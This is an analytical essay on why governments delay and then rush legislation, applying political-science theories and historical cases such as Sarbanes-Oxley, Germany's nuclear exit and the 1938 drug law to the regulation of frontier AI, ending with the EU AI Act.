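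Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, doubts that evidence could disprove such explanations. Researchers cannot observe what a player wants, so they often infer it from the decision they are trying to explain. When a British government with a strong majority made concessions on pension reform, for instance, one researcher preserved the theory by counting the government as several veto players. Results also vary between studies. One found that veto points let interest groups block health reform, while another found that governments with more parties carried out more substantial economic reform. A fair test would record each player's position before the vote. Tsebelis's theory would fail that test if Congress passed a strict AI law, without overriding a veto, while the House, the Senate or the president still preferred having no law.

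### How pressure builds up

Tsebelis treats each decision separately, whereas Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones study how policy changes over decades. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, is named after a theory in biology that species change little for long periods and then change quickly. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 2000) describes American policy in similar terms. Most programmes barely change from year to year, but Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, in one large step.

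They argue that Congress can attend to only a few subjects at a time and leaves the rest to specialists in committees, agencies and industry, who usually absorb small disturbances. Once national leaders take up a subject, more people get involved, and each new move draws more attention. Advocates can speed this up by taking the subject to a more receptive institution, as Anthropic did when it proposed state laws as a backstop for an inactive Congress. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) adds the idea of friction, the effort an institution requires to turn new information or preferences into policy. It argues that friction leads to long quiet periods and dramatic bursts of change rather than permanent gridlock.

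Suppose circumstances move one step away from the existing rules every year. A legislature without friction adjusts by one step a year, but one that acts only when the gap reaches five steps does nothing for four years and then moves five steps at once. If AI doubles the speed of change, the second legislature acts in the third year and has to move six steps. Political polarisation should raise the threshold, and *Measuring the stasis* argues that it has made the quiet periods in American policy longer and the bursts rarer. Federal AI policy is therefore more likely to come as a large package after years of inaction than as a series of modest yearly statutes.

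Punctuated equilibrium theory describes the overall pattern of change across many subjects, but it cannot predict whether Congress will act on AI in 2027 or 2031. In 2012, the political scientist David Prindle questioned whether the term, borrowed from biology, was more than a metaphor. The theory's supporters also think it needs more work, and *Explaining Punctuations* tries to explain what "friction" consists of and when it makes change more or less abrupt. A decade of small, regular federal AI laws would count against the theory, but one subject cannot settle whether it is right. Statistics on many subjects, such as government budgets, provide a stronger test.

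### What opens the window

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) comes closer to explaining the timing. Kingdon distinguished three "streams" that run largely separately: the problems officials worry about, the proposals specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the national mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem and a favourable political moment coincide. People who have spent years promoting a proposal then present it as the answer, and they have to act quickly because attention soon moves elsewhere.

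In September 2026, Congress had two of the three elements. The industry itself had warned of a problem, and bills that had cleared committee offered proposals. The third element, political support, was missing because an election was close and the party leaders were divided. The new majorities in January change the politics without any new discovery about AI.

Kingdon's account also suggests that most of the text of a crisis law will have been written before the crisis. If a serious AI incident occurs in 2027, legislators will probably turn to something like the FRONTIER Act, because it already exists. Using an existing draft makes it less dangerous to legislate quickly, since experts and companies may have criticised the draft for years. But the draft may address a different risk from the one that caused the incident. For example, legislators responding to a cyberattack could pass a bill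 designed with biological weapons in mind.

Gary Mucciaroni argued in 1992 that the streams are less independent than Kingdon supposed, and that Kingdon paid too little attention to institutions. Specialists do write proposals with the politics in mind, and Trahan has already started rewriting her bill for the new Congress. Analysts also risk recognising windows only after a law has passed. The theory would be seriously weakened if Congress passed a major AI law built on ideas that no specialist had circulated before the incident.

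Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or potentially harmful, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Officials and companies therefore cannot contain the news or agree on a response in private. Groups that want change cite the event as proof that change is needed, while defenders of the existing rules try to present it as an isolated accident. Birkland found that an event's effect on policy depends largely on whether organised groups are there to use it. Environmental groups were ready to press for new rules after oil spills, but few comparable groups were there to do so after hurricanes.

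Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to international AI rules in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report from the British institute Chatham House. They consider binding agreement nearly impossible at present because the United States and China are competing for an advantage. They think a crisis might change that by shortening the time for decisions and weakening vetoes.

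The cases in the report suggest that the size of a disaster matters less than one might expect. In the 2008 financial crisis, major economies suffered similar harm, the causes were fairly clear, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, but governments disputed its origin and blamed each other, and Chatham House finds that little or no lasting international machinery resulted. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and led to reforms in Britain, but to very few international rules. These three cases were chosen for contrast, so they cannot show how often crises produce laws, but they suggest that an AI incident whose cause remains disputed could produce no new law, however serious it was.

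In 2021, Rob DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues argued that the concept of focusing events needed refining for long crises such as the pandemic. Some AI harms may also build up slowly. Gradual job losses, for example, would not cause shared alarm on a single day, as a power grid failure would. If new bills and hearings turned out to be no more likely after highly publicised AI incidents than in quiet months, that would be evidence against Birkland's theory.

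### How alarm spreads

While Birkland's groups compete over what an event means, members of the public also influence one another. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the psychological finding that people judge a danger to be more likely when they can easily think of an example. After a striking event, some people express alarm. Others who know little about the subject reasonably take that alarm as information, and still others have doubts but keep quiet because they do not want to seem callous. The doubts disappear from public debate, examples of the danger become easier to recall, and more people join in. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade.

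One of Kuran and Sunstein's main cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State near a chemical waste site. Within a few months, the case had heightened fears of industrial waste across the country. They write that scientists later found the alleged health hazards essentially unfounded, but the policies and the fear survived. Anyone who publicly doubted them had little to gain, since one voice would not change the consensus. This is another source of lock-in, even where no veto player defends the rule. Kuran and Sunstein also think cascades help explain why some American safety rules cost $100,000 for each life they save and others well over $10 million.

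Their theory allows that some alarm is justified. Cascades can draw attention to a serious danger that the public has ignored, and a quick response may then do good. Companies start cascades as activists do, and have publicised unusually large damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits. The same facts can lead to very different outcomes depending on the first reports. If early coverage describes an AI incident as a minor malfunction, people who warn of worse may look foolish, and a cascade of reassurance could delay a rule that the evidence supports.

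Kuran and Sunstein see Congress's two chambers, its committees and the president's veto as protection against hasty laws, because a panic in one chamber cannot make law by itself. That protection is strongest when the panic is local. A nationwide cascade affects all these veto points at once, which is how the probabilities in the eight-stage example could rise together.

*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) criticises Sunstein's later book *Laws of Fear* for portraying the public as irrational. It argues that people see risks in ways that fit their cultural values, so a fear that looks like an error to an economist may express a view of what a good society is. If so, leaving the decision to experts would remove those values from it along with any factual mistakes. After a well-publicised AI incident, a pure cascade should make most groups more alarmed, whereas Kahan and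 colleagues would expect groups with different values to draw different lessons. A cascade would also be a poor explanation if anonymous surveys showed that people were just as alarmed in private as in public, and that the best-informed were as alarmed as everyone else.

### When the legislature stays blocked

A law's effects can change while its text stays the same. A computing threshold, for instance, can become stricter or looser in practice. In *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, Callander and Krehbiel (2014) ask what a divided legislature can do about this.

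Suppose two groups of legislators can each block a bill. On a scale from 0 to 10, one wants a rule's effect to be 0, the other wants it to be 10, and it is now 5. They cannot agree on any other number, because every move helps one and hurts the other. But next year changing technology will shift the effect to either 1 or 9, with equal probability. If each side's loss is the square of its distance from what it wants, the side that wants 10 expects to lose 25 this year and 41 next year (the average of 81 and 1), for a total of 66. An agency that adjusted the rule to keep its effect at 5 would reduce that total to 50. The other side's figures are the same, so both gain by handing the decision to the agency.

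Both sides would accept an agency that aimed somewhat off centre, anywhere between about 4.3 and 5.7. If the shift is 2 steps instead of 4, that range shrinks to between 4.8 and 5.2. The faster a technology changes, the more a deadlocked legislature should be willing to delegate. Deadlock also makes the delegation stable, because the legislators would struggle to agree to take the power back.

Callander and Krehbiel note that legislators who control the agenda may restrict the agency to pull the result towards themselves, even though everyone loses some of the benefit. The model also leaves out the president's power over appointments, and that power may explain why Congress has not created such an agency for frontier AI. If each party expects the next president to appoint someone who aims at 1 or at 9, neither can count on an agency near the middle. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* challenges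 the framework by modelling policies that lose effectiveness as the world changes and reaching a very different view of gridlock. Callander and Krehbiel's theory would look wrong if legislators trusted an agency to stay near the centre, faced rapid change in the technology, and still refused to delegate.

Presidents can act without waiting for new legislation if they already have a grant of power they can use. William Howell explained in *Power without Persuasion* (2003) that a president's order changes policy at once, and opponents in Congress must then pass a bill to undo it, usually with two-thirds of both chambers to overcome a veto. The same veto points that can block a statute therefore make the order hard to reverse. Courts can still strike it down, but someone has to sue first. Tsebelis similarly expects officials and judges to have more freedom when veto players disagree.

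Howell's theory predicts more executive orders on AI when Congress is too divided to pass a law or reverse the president. Under the theory, divided party control of government need not lead to more orders, because a strong opposition majority can resist the president. The Democratic majorities of 2027 will therefore be a useful test of the theory.

Acting alone has a cost on three of the four tests of haste:

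- Evidence. A committee hearing puts competing experts on the public record. An order can rest on a memo that nobody outside the White House has read.
- Consultation. An order takes effect without a public comment period, and the people it affects may first learn of it when it is signed.
- Durability. The next president can revoke it on the first day, as happened to Biden's AI order, so companies have less reason to invest in compliance. This makes a bad order easier to correct than a bad statute, but it also makes a good one easier to lose.

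Presidents must also work with existing statutes. An administration that wants to control access to a model may use export law, as this one did in June 2026, because that law lets it act quickly, even though legislators did not design it for AI.

Andrew Rudalevige's *By Executive Order* (2021) uses White House records to show that many orders begin in the agencies and go through long bargaining among them, rather than with a president acting alone. Such an order may have had more expert review than its sudden publication suggests. Howell's account would lose support if presidents issued as many important AI orders when Congress could easily pass or reverse a policy as when it could not.

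### Four political systems

In theory, the United States is prone to both delay and haste. Its separate veto players hold up statutes while pressure to act builds, and a crisis can then lead several of them to drop their opposition at once. If statutes remain stalled, the president has reason to act alone.

A parliamentary system with a single-party majority has essentially one veto player, so haste is the greater danger. But such a government can still choose not to act. Wilkinson and colleagues note that Britain's government promised AI regulation and then prioritized American investment. Coalition governments behave more like the United States, because each party whose votes the government needs can block a bill.

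The European Union can be expected to move slowly toward a decision and then rush at the end. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must approve the same text. A small group of negotiators from these two bodies and the European Commission settles the final differences, often against a deadline. Voting rules greatly affect the earlier stages. Tsebelis recounts that after a treaty that took effect in 1987 moved the Council from unanimity to qualified majority voting, member states completed the single market within five years.

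China's agencies can act quickly when senior leaders agree on a goal. Its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and final ones in July. Ministries bargain and obstruct each other on matters that leaders have not settled, which can cause delay, but haste should be the more common fault. Outsiders have few ways to stop a rule, and officials may hear about its defects only after it takes effect. The same agencies can also revise a bad rule in months, whereas Congress might need years to repeal one.

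## What past laws and decisions made in haste show

Political scientists can explain why governments sometimes act in a rush, but their theories don't establish how rushed decisions turn out. The earlier example of acting now or waiting assigned a value of −40 to a law rushed through after an incident. That figure was invented, and it made delay look dangerous. Past laws help test that assumption. Case histories show how particular laws went right or wrong, and statistics show whether hurried decisions do worse on average.

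### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In December 2001, the American energy company Enron went bankrupt as its accounting fraud came to light. The telecoms company WorldCom followed in July 2002. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July. It created a national board to oversee auditors and required auditors to check each listed company's internal controls, its procedures for preventing theft and false accounts.

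In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, Yale law professor Romano (2005) criticized four other provisions. They require audit committees made up entirely of independent directors, bar companies from buying certain consulting services from their own auditors, ban company loans to executives, and make executives certify the accounts. The House debated its bill for one day. The Senate debated for a week, but its leaders cut the debate short because senators wanted to offer more than 90 amendments. Of the 53 senators who spoke, eight mentioned audit committees and six mentioned loans. Nobody in the House mentioned either. Both chambers' bills at first only required companies to disclose loans to executives, but two senators changed that rule to a ban without floor debate in the Senate.

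Romano argues that Congress ignored research it could have used. She found sixteen studies on whether fully independent audit committees improve a company's performance or accounts. Ten found no benefit, one had inconsistent results, and she considers three of the other five unreliable. A few studies suggested that a director with financial expertise helps more, yet the Act requires companies only to disclose whether they have one. If she is right, these provisions were hasty rather than premature, because the relevant research was already available when Congress passed them.

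However, her count overstates what Congress could have known. Seven of the sixteen studies are dated 2003 or later, although drafts of some may have circulated earlier. Most of the studies also compare companies that chose their own committees, so they cannot establish what happens when a law imposes one.

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies and reached a milder verdict. By one estimate, the audits of internal controls cost the thousand largest American companies an average of $5.9 million each in the first year. Costs fell by 15 to 40% in the second year, and by roughly another quarter after 2007, when the oversight board let auditors concentrate on the main risks. Smaller companies paid more in proportion to their size. Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below the requirement's threshold, a market value of $75 million, and found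 that the requirement raised audit fees by 86%. Congress permanently exempted companies below that threshold in 2010.

Accounts seem to have improved. Auditors detected 6% of the corporate frauds in one sample before the Act and 24% afterwards. The share of audited companies that failed the check on internal controls fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010. But the Act applied to nearly all large listed companies at once, so researchers had no good comparison group, and companies might have become more careful after the scandals anyway. The same problem affects claims of harm. Critics blamed the Act for a fall in investment that had begun by 1999. Coates and Srinivasan conclude that the research cannot determine whether the Act did more good than harm. Brown concedes in *Criticizing the Critics* (2006) that Congress drafted the Act unevenly and did not fully vet it, but thinks corporate governance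 improved.

The most expensive part of the Act was easier to reverse than its critics usually acknowledge. Congress left the auditing standards to the new board, which could relax them without another statute. Romano's four provisions were harder to change because Congress wrote them into the law. It gave them no expiry dates, though it had put expiry dates on parts of the USA PATRIOT Act nine months earlier.

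### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. In 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of twelve years, which would have kept the last one open until 2036, according to DW's *German utilities win nuclear dispute*. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Merkel's government announced a moratorium three days later, according to BASE, Germany's office for nuclear waste safety, and the states soon ordered the oldest reactors off the grid. On 30 June, parliament voted to close eight reactors permanently and the other nine by 2022.

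The government did collect evidence before the vote. The German Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan* describes the work of two expert panels. In May, engineers reported that German plants appeared better prepared than Fukushima for floods and power failures. Two weeks later, an ethics commission wrote that the risks of nuclear energy might not have changed but people's perception of them had. It recommended that Germany give up nuclear power within ten years. A democracy may decide to accept less risk than before, but Fukushima had revealed little about the condition of Germany's own reactors.

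The first closures lacked proper consultation. The state of Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to shut down its Biblis plant without properly hearing the company, and the courts later ruled the order unlawful, according to Power Magazine. *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*, from the industry site World Nuclear News, adds that the states had not referred to independent regulatory advice on the plants' safety. The June law did better on consultation. Germans had argued about nuclear power since the 1970s, and over 80% of members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted for the exit, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Looking back*.

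Parliament made the law hard to reverse. Some members of the governing coalition wanted a clause that would have let a later government revisit the decision, but negotiators rejected it in the final round, according to AFP's *Germany to scrap nuclear power by 2022* (2011). Most of the law could stand, but parts of it violated the right to property, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary of its 2016 ruling. For example, the fixed closing dates left some companies unable to use output quotas they had held since 2002. The court gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to fix this. Parliament passed an amendment that year, but the court later held that it had not fixed the problem. The companies had claimed losses of about €19 billion, and the government settled with them in 2021 for about €2.4 billion.

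The largest costs may have come from the coal that replaced nuclear power. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a model on hourly data from German power plants to predict each plant's output with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. Most of the social cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, which people notice far less than a reactor accident.

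The economists first estimated that the closures cost about $12 billion a year. A widely reported figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year, which appears in the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, comes from that early work. In the final version, Jarvis and his co-authors (2022) lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They still conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to believe that the closures' benefits exceed their costs. Suppose an accident would cost €500 billion, an invented figure. The closures would then have to prevent about one accident every 167 years (a 0.6% yearly chance) to justify €3 billion a year, or one every 63 years (1.6%) to justify €8 billion.

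These estimates measure the cost of closing the reactors, not the cost of deciding quickly. The 2002 law would have closed many of the same reactors even without Fukushima, and the extension that Merkel reversed was less than a year old. A slower debate might also have ended in the same vote. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) cites a 2015 survey in which 81% of Germans supported the exit. The damage clearly caused by haste is smaller, and consists of the unlawful closure orders and the years of litigation over property rights.

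### The drug law of 1938

In autumn 1937, an American company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company had checked the product's flavour, appearance and smell but not its safety, which no law required it to test. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not.

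President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths became known. The Act required a company to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

Congress had been considering a reform of the food and drug laws since 1933. Manufacturers, publishers and consumer groups had fought over it for years, so most of the bill had received long public scrutiny. But the requirement to prove safety before sale, now the best-known part of the Act, was added only after the disaster. For the first test of haste, the time spent on that requirement is therefore counted from autumn 1937.

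The new requirement was still well supported by evidence. Within weeks of the deaths, the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, sent Congress a detailed public report on them. The report described a specific failure, the sale of an untested drug, and the new rule addressed it directly. Congress also chose a fairly light rule. Officials had proposed licences for new drugs, but the Act let a drug go on sale automatically unless the FDA objected.

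The 1938 Act's greatest success began in 1960, when the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey used its powers to hold up thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Few such births occurred in the United States, where the drug never went on general sale. Prevented harms are usually invisible, but here the European births showed what the American law had helped to avoid.

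Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug works, not only that it is safe. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and cost patients more than it saved them. His criticism does not apply directly to the 1938 Act's safety requirement, but later legislators built on that requirement, so any judgement of the Act depends partly on whether their additions count as its effects.

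### Bomb-making instructions and encryption

In April 1995, a truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Senator Dianne Feinstein soon introduced a measure whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The draft would have covered chemistry teachers and mining engineers as well as terrorists.

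Congress left the ban out of its 1996 terrorism law and asked the Justice Department to study bomb-making instructions. The department reported in 1997 that anyone could easily find them in libraries and bookshops, and it recommended a narrower offence based on the speaker's intent. Congress adopted one in 1999, making it a crime to teach bomb-making with the intention that someone will use the information for a violent federal crime, or while knowing that the person being taught plans to do so. This final version, adopted four years after the first draft, passed the tests of evidence and consultation that the draft had failed, because a veto point had given the government time to find out what the law needed to cover.

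The US government had long treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes, and in the 1990s it applied the same rules to commercial software, even though companies now wanted encryption for online payments. In practice, exporters could get quick approval only for weak products, typically with 40-bit keys. Such a key has 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and a 128-bit key has 2<sup>88</sup> times as many. In 1995, the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possible values on about a hundred ordinary computers.

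In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a chip called Clipper, which would have encrypted phone calls while the government held copies of the keys. Officials kept the encryption method secret, so outsiders could not check it properly. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the part that gave the government access. In 1996, a committee of the National Research Council, most of whose members had seen classified material, concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without secret information. It recommended looser controls on encryption, and the government lifted most of them in 2000.

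The export controls were not hasty, since they dated from the Cold War and no single event prompted them. Their main fault was lock-in, because officials kept applying a rule for military equipment after the technology had become part of ordinary commerce. Clipper failed the test of disclosed evidence. Reversing the export controls did not undo all the damage. In 2015, fifteen years after the government dropped them, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the weak "export-grade" encryption that software makers had added to comply.

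### What the cases can show

The table gives a rough verdict on each decision. Some verdicts are debatable, especially where a law has both good and bad provisions.

| Decision | Time from trigger | Evidence used and disclosed | Consultation | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley: Romano's four provisions | 8 months after Enron's bankruptcy | Weak | Weak | Hard |
| Sarbanes-Oxley: auditing standards | Set by the new board from 2004 | Better | Better | Fairly easy |
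| German closure orders, March 2011 | Days | Weak | Weak | Possible for three months |
| German exit law | Under 4 months | Mixed | Fairly good | Hard |
| 1938 drug law | About 8 months | Strong | Good for most of the bill | Hard |
| First bomb-making draft, 1995 | Weeks | Weak | Weak | Never became law |
| Encryption export controls | No single trigger | Largely secret | Weak | Took most of a decade |

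Whether lawmakers considered the evidence seems to matter more than how quickly they acted. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley and the drug law in about eight months each, and the encryption controls were bad policy even though they were not rushed. The drug law, a success, was based on a public investigation of what had gone wrong, while senators barely discussed the research on the four Sarbanes-Oxley provisions that Romano examined.

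But seven decisions cannot establish a general rule, particularly since writers choose famous cases. Suppose 20 of 100 hurried laws fail badly, and historians write about half of the failures but only a tenth of the rest. A reader would find ten failures and eight other laws, and might conclude that more than half of hurried laws fail badly, when the true figure is one in five. The drug law is well known partly because thalidomide showed its value, but other laws may have prevented disasters that no one can identify.

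The histories are better evidence of how haste causes damage than of how often it does. They can show that RWE did not get a proper hearing, or that two senators changed a disclosure rule into a ban without debate. To find out whether such faults are common, researchers need to study many decisions of the same kind, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

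The FDA makes many such decisions. In 1992, Congress let the agency charge companies fees for reviewing new drugs, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the agency then began approving an unusual number of drugs in the weeks before a deadline. They also compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times.

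The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the agency's most serious kind, and 3.3 times the odds of having a company discontinue at least one form of the drug.

Few drugs leave the market for safety reasons, so these figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the withdrawal odds ratio runs from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. Across the interval, that share would range from 2.6% to 36%. FDA staff also challenged the data in a letter to the journal.

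Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so be approved near the deadline, which would make the deadline look harmful even if it had no effect on the quality of the review. However, the comparison group also includes drugs approved after their deadlines, and those reviews were probably difficult too. In a 2012 follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter and three new co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines. Data from the agency's advisory committees suggested that this may be because the deadlines weakened discussion in the last stage of the review.

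The comparison group also contains drugs that the agency approved well before their deadlines, and so more quickly. The result therefore fits better with the idea that reviewers make more mistakes when a fixed date forces them to finish than with the idea that fast reviews are worse than slow ones. A deadline could cause such mistakes even in a review lasting ten months.

Deadlines can also do more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews under the 1992 law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to patients sooner. They estimated that at most 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs later withdrawn.

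Approving a drug is much simpler than writing a statute. Drug reviewers follow a standard procedure, apply one law and can later withdraw the drug. Legislators bargain over which problem to address as well as how to address it. The drug studies are good evidence that a deadline can harm experts' decisions, but they don't show how much harm one would do in a parliament.

### Poor laws in Italy

In *From Weber to Kafka* (2021), Gabriele Gratton, Luigi Guiso, Claudio Michelacci and Massimo Morelli studied legislation by politicians who want to look competent. Voters cannot see competence directly, but they can see that a politician has passed a reform. If voters will not learn whether the reform works until after the next election, even an incompetent politician has a reason to pass one.

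With invented numbers, suppose a minister has a 50% chance of keeping office without passing any reform. A reform whose effects are still unknown at the election raises the chance to 70%, but one that voters already know has failed lowers it to 10%. If r is the chance that a bad reform's failure becomes known in time, passing it gives the minister a chance of

0.7 × (1 − r) + 0.1 × r = 0.7 − 0.6r.

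This is more than 50% whenever r is below one third. Political instability lowers r, because a minister who expects an election next year will face the voters before the results arrive. Slow courts and agencies also lower r, because they take longer to put a law into effect. The resulting poor laws slow the courts and agencies further, which makes the next bad reform easier to hide. Gratton and colleagues call the end result a "Kafkaesque" bureaucracy.

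In Italy, corruption scandals destroyed the main parties in the early 1990s, and politicians' careers suddenly became much less secure. Gratton and colleagues compared legislation from before and after this shock, judging quality partly by how clearly the laws were written. They found that poor-quality laws increased significantly and the bureaucracy became less efficient.

A comparison over time in one country cannot rule out other causes. Italy also changed its electoral system in 1993 and had to adapt its laws to a growing number of European rules. Nor does the quality of a law's drafting show whether its aim is sensible or whether it does harm. But under the theory, there is a danger that the four tests of haste could miss, because a minister can consult widely and collect evidence for a law whose main purpose is to be finished before an election.

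### Budgets that barely move and then jump

In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Bryan Jones, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues studied an even larger set of decisions, the yearly changes in each category of government spending in several Western democracies. Most changes were tiny, a few were enormous, and moderate ones were rarer than a bell curve predicts. If governments had been adjusting spending steadily to many small, unrelated pieces of news, the changes should have roughly followed that curve.

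The changes fitted a power function, in which the frequency of a change is inversely proportional to its size raised to some power. Very large changes are therefore unusual, but much more common than they would be in a normal distribution. In a normal distribution, a change of more than four standard deviations is about 700 times as rare as one of more than two. If the chance of exceeding a given size instead falls with the square of that size, doubling the size makes a change only four times as rare.

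Jones and colleagues found this pattern in both presidential and parliamentary systems. In most of the countries, budget increases were more abrupt than cuts, and local budgets were smoother than national ones. This is some of the strongest evidence for punctuated equilibrium, the theory that institutions resist change until pressure forces a large one.

A jump in a budget can be the right decision. Spending on an epidemic should jump when the epidemic starts, and a year without change may be the failure. The study also measures the size of changes, not how long anyone deliberated over them. It supports the prediction that governments often wait and then make a large change at once, but it provides no evidence that the change will be a bad one, which the argument that delay leads to rushed regulation also assumes.

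### Speed and what comes with it

The cases and the statistics agree most about how haste affects the last stage of a decision. The advisory committee data suggest that a deadline can weaken the final discussion of a drug. The time limit on the Senate debate meant that Romano's four provisions received no scrutiny on the floor. In Germany, the coalition dropped the review clause in its final round of talks, and the states closed reactors before hearing from their owners. In each case, the decision-makers skipped a step that would probably have taken only days or weeks.

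More time would not always have helped. Romano compares Sarbanes-Oxley with the American securities laws of the 1930s, which followed several years of Senate hearings and an election that changed both Congress and the president. She thinks those laws also missed the real cause of the crisis, disastrous monetary policy. Before Congress passed a law on grain futures in 1921, an agricultural economist and grain traders explained at hearings how the market worked, but many legislators attacked their integrity instead of answering them. Romano's examples suggest that hostility towards an industry can do as much damage as a short timetable, though supporters of securities regulation would reject much of her account.

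A crisis often produces both haste and hostility. After Enron, the accounting firms and large companies that would normally have challenged a bill had lost their credibility, and Republicans who disliked the Democrats' version feared voting against it. Because the companies were silent, Congress heard fewer self-interested objections, but it also missed information that only those companies had. A government could move just as quickly and still ask companies to point out errors, though it would then have to judge which of their warnings were honest.

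Whether a remedy fits the cause of the crisis also seems to matter more than how soon it arrives. An untested drug killed people in 1937, and the 1938 law required tests. This simple connection may explain why the law could succeed even though its most important clause was new. By contrast, Romano finds little connection between the four provisions she studied and the reasons Enron failed. In Germany, the engineers found the country's plants better protected against the kind of accident that had happened in Japan.

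Preparation also helps. Chatham House points out that countries agreed on binding nuclear safety conventions after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, despite the Cold War, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already gave them a place to negotiate. They adopted the first two within five months. Congress was already debating a bill when Elixir Sulfanilamide began to kill people. But an old proposal can be wrong for a new crisis. Former regulators had promoted a broader ban on auditors' consulting services for years before Enron, and Romano thinks the ban did little to prevent another such fraud.

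None of these studies isolates the effect of speed. Crises combine short timetables with public anger, weakened opponents and politicians who want to be seen acting, so any of these could cause a bad result. The drug studies come closest because the deadlines did not depend on a scandal, but they concern experts rather than legislators. A stronger test would take many laws passed after similar incidents, record how long each legislature spent on its law and whom it heard, and have reviewers who do not know those facts judge the results ten years later.

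Until someone does this, the −40 for a rushed law in the earlier example looks like one possibility among several. The 1938 law would get a positive number. Researchers disagree on whether the number for Sarbanes-Oxley should be positive or negative, and for the German exit law the sign depends on whether it is compared with the 2002 phase-out or the 2010 extension. If rushed laws turn out well often enough, waiting for better knowledge is less risky than Anthropic suggests in its warning about knee-jerk regulation. But the incident that prompts the law would still do harm. In 1937, more than 100 people died before Congress required the safety tests that could have saved them.

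## AI laws written under time pressure

Most AI laws are too recent for anyone to judge their results, but their drafting histories are public. These show when lawmakers changed each text, whom they heard from first, and how soon they had to fix it.

### The late addition to the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, after a consultation that drew more than 1,200 responses. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use.

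Member governments noticed this gap before ChatGPT drew public attention to it. In November 2021 a compromise text in the Council mentioned general-purpose AI, mainly to exempt its makers from most of the duties. The Council's formal position of 6 December 2022, adopted six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk duties would apply to such systems. In June 2023 the Parliament asked for direct duties on the developers of foundation models. France, Germany and Italy objected in November, weeks before the final talks, and proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Negotiators reached agreement late on 8 December 2023, at the end of a session spread over three days.

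Under the compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, the law presumes that it carries "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Biden's October 2023 order had used a threshold ten times higher. Neither the Commission's 2021 impact assessment nor its consultation had covered these requirements for general-purpose models.

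The negotiators did leave room for correction. The Commission can change the computing threshold without a new law, and a code of practice fills in the details. Much of the consultation took place after the law had passed, when almost 1,000 people helped draft the code. The code appeared in July 2025, two months late and three weeks before the duties began. The Commission could not fine developers under these rules until August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well the rules work.

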